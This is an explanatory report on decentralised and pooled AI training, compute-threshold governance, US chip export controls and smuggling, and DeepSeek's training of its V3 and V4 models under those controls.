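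Contributors ran 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and the team added a few of its own. Over 40 days in 2026 they trained the model on 500 billion tokens, while contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of theoretical hardware speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. Training took about 2.6×10²² operations, which 19 H100s could have done in the same 40 days at 400 trillion operations a second each.

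Not every home could join even this run, because the team required a connection of 200 megabits a second, over three times the typical upload speed. Avraham and colleagues wanted no central control over the training itself, but they still needed a central service to decide who could take part. It checked each machine's memory and software before admitting it, and could later shut it out.

Macrocosmos has used the same approach on a much larger model, Orion-100B. It split the model's 100 billion parameters into 16 groups of layers and trained three copies on 48 separate A100s, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need two trillion tokens, which would take seven years at the network's speed of 9,000 tokens a second. The run shows that the software can handle a model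 of this size, but it did not produce a useful one.

| Run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Participants' hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 19% | Servers with eight H100s |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 152% | Servers with at least eight B200s |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.2% | Single A100s |
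| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 8% | Mostly consumer cards |

### Post-training, and a return to one cluster

Trial-and-error training suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Most of the work is generating attempts at a task, and a contributor's machine can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model while the new one downloads. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way over an open network. It started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so the network did only the last stage of training. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

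For INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training project, Prime Intellect went back to an ordinary cluster. The company had more experience with pooled training than almost anyone, so its choice suggests that a cluster is still better for developers who can afford one.

### How far pooled runs are from the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used 4.8×10²³ operations, which is within that range and less than a hundredth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

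Since 2020, the compute used in the largest pooled runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculates that pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but doesn't expect that to happen this decade. Growth has been slower recently. Covenant-72B came 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, an increase of just under fivefold a year, which is too slow to close the gap.

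There are enough chips in the world for much larger runs. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, with less than 2% of them in the largest data centre. The difficulty is getting their owners to contribute. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached a peak of 2.4×10¹⁸ operations a second simulating proteins. A hundred days at that speed would give 2×10²⁵ operations, about enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted some $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI chips could support a frontier run. Epoch estimates from these two cases that pooled networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

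A single donor can still provide more computing power than any pool has. In September 2026, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori gave GPU time to Marin, an open research project, to train a model with 535 billion parameters. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a plan to train on 18 trillion tokens, with 23 billion parameters active for each token. That comes to 2.5×10²⁴ operations, five times as many as it took to train Covenant-72B.

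Low-communication training also helps the leading companies, which have far more chips to connect. They use related methods to link their own sites, partly because it is hard to get several gigawatts of power in one place. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. In April 2026 Google DeepMind presented *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a version of DiLoCo for distant data centres that handles hardware failures better.

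### Does pooling weaken controls on large clusters?

Some AI rules apply only above a set amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act has extra requirements for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and a Californian law covers developers who exceed 10²⁶. Spreading the chips across different places doesn't exempt a developer, but it could make the training harder to detect. Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power use, and few organisations own them, so *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls them "an attractive lever for AI governance".

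Rahman, who works at MIRI, argues that governing AI through compute is becoming less effective, based on a simulation of a rich developer that hides its hardware in many small sites. Rahman concluded that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a customer could divide a training run among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees enough to report. It calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, visible clusters "increasingly fragile".

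The simulation extrapolates a long way. Its main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model, and it assumes that the developer has enough good text and can keep the project secret for up to two years. A run that passes a threshold also may not match a frontier model, because small sites have too little memory for a very large model and the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. By Rahman's own figures, a hidden run equivalent to 10²⁶ operations would produce a model about as good as an efficient run with a fifth as many operations. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since the frontier companies also train their models for longer than is strictly efficient, but it undercuts Rahman's claim that such models could be as capable as the current frontier.

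Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* takes the calmer view, and the runs so far support it. Training on an open network is hard to hide, because these networks recruit strangers and often publish their progress live. A secretive company wouldn't need volunteers, but it would have to buy more chips than for an ordinary cluster, since scattered chips are less efficient. Rahman therefore considers tracking chip sales one of the better countermeasures, along with rewarding whistleblowers and limiting the total memory of unregistered clusters. Monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, because the updates are small and easy to disguise.

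Barnett also suggests a memory limit and, if that isn't enough, a lower limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, but warns that lowering the size limit would make monitoring more intrusive. It could also quickly affect small developers. The strictest proposal Rahman considers would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The 96 gaming cards that trained Puro-2B have a combined peak speed equal to about 20 H100s.

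## US chip export controls: what they restrict and what they leave free

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips since October 2022, while the cluster limits that Rahman and Barnett discuss are only proposals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires sellers to get a licence to export these chips to China and some other countries. In November 2026 it extended the rules to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls can block training on thousands of data-centre chips, but they don't cover published code, data or model weights. A Chinese company can also still train a model the size of GPT-3 on rented chips without anyone applying for a licence.

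### Why chips are easier to control than code

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and three companies supply nearly all the memory. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so shipping a server from Taiwan to Malaysia can require a US licence.

Chips are also physical goods. A server with eight H100s weighs over 100 kilograms, draws about ten kilowatts and has to pass through customs. Its owner can't copy it and will want to replace it within a few years.

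Code and text cost almost nothing to copy, and US export regulations exclude most published information and software. Both count as published once anyone can get them and share them freely. PyTorch, research papers, Common Crawl and the weights of open-weight models normally qualify, so a student in Beijing can legally download all of them.

The US government tried to restrict software exports in the 1990s by treating strong encryption programs as weapons. One of these programs, PGP, soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally export, and the government relaxed the rules a few years later.

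### How BIS measures a chip

BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), their peak speed in trillions of operations a second times the bit length, using whichever number format gives the highest result. It ignores the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for matrices in which half the numbers are zero. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

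1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so 989 × 16 gives the same result. TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a great deal in training, so some of the rules limit those separately.

### From October 2022 to May 2026

The first rule, from October 2022, covered chips with a score of at least 4,800 on this scale that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. BIS normally refused licences to send them to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips.

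A year later BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the rule. It also limited computing speed per area of silicon, so that a buyer couldn't get the same computing power by combining many small chips. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the package as closing loopholes in the first rule. From 17 November 2023 sellers also needed a licence to supply any company that was headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the company was located.

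The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have gone much further by requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide. It exempted 18 close allies and small orders. According to Export Compliance Daily, sellers could ship up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to any one buyer outside the embargoed countries. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but left published weights exempt.

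Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of these requirements, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was a rule, so it couldn't formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected the finding to have little practical effect, because the office can't make BIS enforce anything.

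Policy on sales to China also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. Three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the US government received a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

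The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The newer B200 does not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

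An applicant must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers. The applicant can ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies elsewhere, so under this policy a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for use in Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Singapore.

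By then some exporters doubted whether they still needed licences for such subsidiaries, because the 2023 requirement had moved into a part of the regulations that the Diffusion Rule rewrote, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wasn't enforcing that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied. It also let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had, without defining the term.

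### The rule of November 2026

None of these measures stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia that had acquired its chips legally could rent them to a company in Beijing that was barred from buying them.

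The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed much of this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of them.

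According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing counts as significant above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that operate as one. An operator also needs a licence if it begins serving Chinese customers above that limit after the chips arrive. BIS will decide applications case by case.

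Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. This exemption helps companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, but compliance may be hard to check because the same chips can also train language models.

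Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

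Some common cases show what a company with its headquarters in China can now do.

| Action | Is a US licence required? |
|---|---|
| Downloading PyTorch, Common Crawl or an open-weight model | No |
| Buying H200s for use in China | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Renting 700 H100s from a data centre in Japan | No |
| Renting 2,000 H100s from the same data centre | Yes, with case-by-case review |
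| Building a data centre in the United States and using it from China | No |

The last row shows a large gap in the controls. A sale within the United States isn't an export, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary can buy advanced chips without a licence. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology, points this out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. McGuire also writes that the November rule "prohibited" China from renting large quantities of chips, but that word is too strong because BIS can still grant licences.

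The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS issued the rule without the usual public comment period but is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of past rentals "significant but contestable".

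### Which training runs reach the limit

Dividing 12 million by an H100's TPP gives about 758 chips. The table shows how the limit would apply to several training runs if a Chinese company had rented the same hardware from one foreign data centre.

| Training run | Chips | Total TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's match for GPT-2 | 8 H100s | 127,000 | 1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 96 A100s | 479,000 | 4% |
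| Puro-2B, second phase | 96 RTX 5090s | 644,000 | 5% |
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 5.0 million | 41% |
| Olmo 3 | 1,024 H100s | 16.2 million | 135% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32.4 million | 270% |

Total processing performance (TPP) somewhat overstates Puro-2B's share. Its 96 cards equal about 41 H100s by TPP, but only about 20 at the precision that training normally requires.

The limit applies to computing speed but not to how long the chips run, so a company can still do a lot of training below it by taking more time. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, 758 H100s would repeat GPT-3's training in 12 days. Training Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left human viruses out of its training data for safety, would take about 12 weeks. In a year, the same chips could perform 9.6×10²⁴ operations, just short of the 10²⁵ at which the EU's extra requirements begin.

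The rule affects developers who train large general models or run them for many users. It does little about smaller models with dangerous specialist skills. Because the limit is a fixed amount of hardware, developers will also be able to train better models within it each year as algorithms and data improve.

With low-communication methods like DiLoCo, a company could also rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated cloud companies and train one model on all 2,800. BIS might argue that the customer had linked the data centres, but each provider would see only its own share, and the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows.

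Small developers in the five newly listed countries have less freedom to buy chips, because the 12 million limit applies only to remote access and BIS has removed several of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions. Unless another exception applies, a supplier needs a licence to sell a university in São Paulo a single server of H100s, while a start-up in Shanghai can rent 700 H100s in Japan. The university can still rent chips abroad or use an American-owned data centre in Brazil.

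### Can Nvidia sell the RTX 5090 in China?

Exporters need a licence or a special exception to sell Nvidia's RTX 5090 in China. Gaming cards are exempt from the controls only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, and the RTX 5090's is about 6,700. Since January 2026, an application to ship the card from the United States can get case-by-case review, because the card is well below the limits set for the H200.

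Nvidia makes a slower version for China instead. The current one, the RTX 5090 D V2, has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the original's 32. Воробьев (2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found the card at most about 5% slower in games and concluded that the restrictions matter mainly for work with modern AI models. The smaller memory would be a serious problem for a team like the one behind Puro-2B, since training a model with two billion parameters already takes 32 gigabytes.

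### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Buyers in China can get restricted chips through a large illegal trade. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters from the hardware site GamersNexus met middlemen in China who connect buyers with suppliers, and repairers who salvage parts from broken cards. They also report that US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California in August 2025 for allegedly smuggling GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars.

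Prosecutions cover only the cases that investigators find. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the research company SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, far more than prosecutions have revealed. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. This is roughly a thousand times the number of H100s that the new rule lets a Chinese company rent without a licence.

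Part of the evidence on smuggling comes from public trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records its first destination. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China, and ordinary servers can legally take that route.

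The prices are more suspicious. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they say only AI servers could explain. The memory shortage has made ordinary servers more expensive too, but hardly by that much. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The full estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, so outsiders can't check it.

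The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, whose history McGuire recounts mostly from *New York Times* reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS announced its controls on Chinese-owned companies abroad, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a company belonging to Alice Huang, then one of its executives, to a new company in Singapore. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days later. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won Alibaba as a customer, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because the buyer was formally Singaporean.

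Estimates of the amounts differ. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and some of those chips may have gone to China. A headline alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China.

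If Megaspeed was a Singaporean company and kept its chips in South-East Asia, it could legally rent them to Alibaba until November 2026. If it was secretly Chinese, or if the chips moved on to China, somebody probably broke rules already in force. The new rule would have stopped large unlicensed rentals to Alibaba in either case, but false ownership papers and smuggling are enforcement problems.

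Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres can buy chips in the United States without a licence.

### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 and told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senators from both parties were unsatisfied. Scott warned of a possible "cover-up", and Elizabeth Warren called the affair a "huge national security scandal" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

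In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also denied giving confidential information to Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia has created the post of compliance chief and developed software to help detect smuggled chips, but Huang argued that no company can stop the smuggling alone.

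His admission confirms that chips are smuggled, but not how many. McGuire considers that number the most important question of the hearings and writes that Huang "could not, or would not" answer it.

Nvidia now expects its cloud partners abroad to meet a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. It has also warned them that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the new rule, according to Morales (2026) in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks there have suspended loans for data centres.

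### Pending bills and China's own limits

Congress is considering several bills that would make the controls harder for a president to loosen. The House has passed one of them, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The act would put controls on rented chips into law, whereas the November rule is a regulation that BIS can rewrite.

The AI Overwatch Act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, out of China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. Among other things, it would ban sales to China of a whole class of lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese factories need these machines because they can't buy better ones. McGuire expects Congress to pass both acts before the end of 2026.

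Chinese authorities have their own reasons to limit purchases from Nvidia. China's internet regulator has treated some Nvidia chips as a security risk and asked whether they contain backdoors for the US government. The government also wants Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

These efforts have had mixed results. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* describes large purchases of chips that complied with US rules. By June 2026, black-market prices in China for banned Blackwell systems had doubled to as much as $1.1 million (Mujtaba, 2026, *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*). It isn't always clear what the Chinese government has banned. The card maker Colorful denied that China had ever banned the RTX 5090 D V2 (Mujtaba, 2026, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2*).

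### Are the controls worth their cost?

Data and software are already available to everyone, so supporters of the controls focus on computing power, the one major input that the United States can still withhold. The most capable models need enormous amounts of it. BIS argues that such models could help China's armed forces and intelligence services develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Even a temporary lead would give the United States and its allies time to repair vulnerable systems before a rival could exploit them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the day before Huang's hearing, the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI.

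An obvious objection to the controls is that Chinese companies can evade them. If SemiAnalysis is right, these companies have obtained hundreds of thousands of restricted chips despite four years of rules. Supporters can reply that the controls still raise buyers' costs. A buyer who pays twice the normal price gets half as many chips for the same money, and smuggled servers come without the maker's support. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had reached $2.8 million by November 2026, which suggests that Chinese demand far exceeds the illegal supply.

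It is harder to estimate how long the higher cost delays a follower. In the simplified version of Pilz and colleagues' model, a follower is log *R* / log *g* years behind a leader who spends *R* times as much, where a dollar of computing achieves *g* times as much each year as it did the year before. Doubling the follower's costs has the same effect as doubling *R*.

| Effect of the controls on the follower | Extra delay if *g* is 15 | Extra delay if *g* is 2.5 |
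|---|---|---|
| Computing costs twice as much | 3 months | 9 months |
| Computing costs ten times as much | 10 months | 2.5 years |

The first value of *g* comes from Epoch AI's best guesses for chips and software, and the second from the falling cost of matching GPT-2. Both assume that the follower keeps benefiting from new chips and methods as fast as the leader does. If controls also cut the follower off from new generations of chips, the delay would grow over time. The table suggests that a moderate rise in costs delays the follower by months, which is useful mainly if somebody spends that time preparing.

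Opponents argue that the controls damage the American position they are meant to protect. Huang, whose company stands to gain from looser controls, told the Senate that the country is best served "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". CUDA ties developers to Nvidia's chips, but developers who can't buy those chips have to make Chinese ones work, which gives Huawei both revenue and a community of programmers. BIS used a similar argument in January 2026, when it said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

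Supporters of the controls reply that China's government would back domestic chips whatever the United States did. It has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products even when Washington allowed the sales, which weakens the case for selling chips to keep China dependent on them. The United States would also benefit from that dependence only slowly, while a Chinese company could start training on extra H200s as soon as they arrived. The best available evidence on this dispute is how well Chinese developers have managed without these chips.

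Frequent changes weaken the controls whichever side is right. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the administration stopped sales of one chip to China, allowed them again and then approved a much faster chip. This gave Chinese companies good reason to stockpile chips while sales were legal and to invest in alternatives for when they weren't. The United States therefore faced some of the drawbacks of a strict policy without getting its full effect.

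## DeepSeek and Huawei: training under the chip controls

DeepSeek, which the hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, is the best-known developer working under the US controls. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of that year's leading models. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first US rule. It has since adapted its models to chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that is trying to replace both Nvidia's hardware and its CUDA software. Huawei's chips now run DeepSeek's models for the public, but there is much less evidence that they can train one from scratch.

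### What the $5.6 million covers

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU time for each stage and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The reported pretraining hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the compute formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ operations, ten times GPT-3's total. To finish in those hours, each of the 2,048 chips would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, a little less than a well-run job gets from an H100.

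The price excludes salaries and what DeepSeek calls "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". If this exploration took 82% of the effort, as Ai2 estimates for its own work, the project would have used about $31 million of compute. Buying 2,048 H100s and their servers would cost about $92 million at mid-2026 prices. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia GPUs.

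V3's post-training looks almost free partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from a DeepSeek model in the R1 series. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's trial-and-error training at $294,000, which is also not in the table.

### How a mixture of experts saves compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. For each token, the layer scores all 256 experts, sends the token to the eight that score highest and combines their results.

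A few experts can attract most of the tokens, leaving the chips that hold the other experts idle. To counter this, DeepSeek adds a small correction to each expert's score. Suppose two experts compete for the last place among those that will process a token. The first scores 0.60 and is overloaded, while the second scores 0.58. The program lowers the first expert's correction by 0.001 after every training step, so after about 20 steps the second starts to be chosen instead. The correction affects only the choice of experts, and the original scores still determine how much each expert's result counts.

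Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many operations. But a 671-billion-parameter model that did so would also perform better than V3, and a smaller one might have matched V3, so the true saving is less than 18-fold. Using only some of the parameters for each token doesn't save memory, because all of them must still be stored. At 16 bytes per parameter, training V3 would fill the memory of 134 H800s before storing any intermediate results, though DeepSeek reduced this by storing some values at lower precision.

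### Working around slower links

The H800 exchanges up to 400 gigabytes a second with other chips in its server, compared with 900 for the H100. The lower speed mattered for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and tokens had to travel between them. Without countermeasures, the GPUs would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

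DeepSeek's main countermeasure was a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds batches of text into the model from both ends. The model makes predictions for one batch while working out corrections from another, so the chip can calculate for one while it moves data for the other. An hour of calculation and an hour of communication together take little more than an hour. However, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for handling traffic, leaving fewer for calculation.

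The team also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network between servers once for each server, at 50 gigabytes a second, and the faster links inside the server then carry it to the right GPUs. DeepSeek did not use Megatron-LM's method of splitting the matrices inside each layer, because that would have added more traffic.

DeepSeek also had to work around a limit in the H800's eight-bit arithmetic. The chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up products of eight-bit numbers, which caused errors of up to almost 2% in a test on sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

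These methods show that engineering skill can partly make up for limited hardware. V3's training speed was still only about a sixth of the H800's eight-bit peak.

### What DeepSeek borrowed and what it published

DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training framework, though it uses published methods such as the memory-saving scheme from Microsoft's DeepSpeed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on V3's successor, describes extending automatic differentiation and replacing hundreds of small PyTorch operations with faster routines. The engineers wrote the routines in TileLang, a free language for programming accelerators.

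V4 also uses Muon, the update rule from the NanoGPT speedrun. DeepSeek applies the contest's formula eight times and then switches to a second one for two rounds:

x → 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

The second formula takes a strength of 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00, so all directions end up almost exactly equal.

DeepSeek has published its weights, detailed technical reports and many of its fastest routines, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and DeepEP for moving tokens between experts. The Tsinghua team used DeepSeek's eight-bit method to train Puro-2B on gaming cards. Outsiders can use and adapt DeepSeek's models, but they can't repeat the training because DeepSeek has not released its pretraining data.

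DeepSeek also had help that wasn't public. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter in which Representative John Moolenaar cited records of Nvidia's technical support for DeepSeek's use of the H800. Chipmakers often give customers such support, but it means DeepSeek's success didn't come entirely from its own skill.

### Which chips trained V4?

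DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026. Their pretraining compute follows from the published sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Compute relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1× |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 0.8× |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 3× |

V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7×10²⁴ operations, which would cost roughly $20 million on H100s at $3 an hour. Reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors for training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters, reports a narrower claim from Huawei that its chips were used for part of Flash's training. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

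US officials suspect that DeepSeek used banned chips. A senior official told Reuters in February that the company had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes how companies may have installed chips in other countries, let inspectors see them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such a scheme.

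The V4 report describes the backward calculation, which happens only in training, in terms of "streaming multiprocessors", Nvidia's name for the processing units in its GPUs. Nvidia chips therefore probably did much of the training, but the report's wording doesn't specify which ones. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, also write that China's most advanced models still depended on US chips for training.

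Huawei's clearest result with V4 is in post-training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) cites the Shenzhen government's statement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs adjusted all of V4-Pro's weights. Adjusting every weight demands a lot of memory and communication between chips, because training V4-Pro takes about 26 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. But post-training is usually far shorter than pretraining. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) calls the result a leap but notes that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

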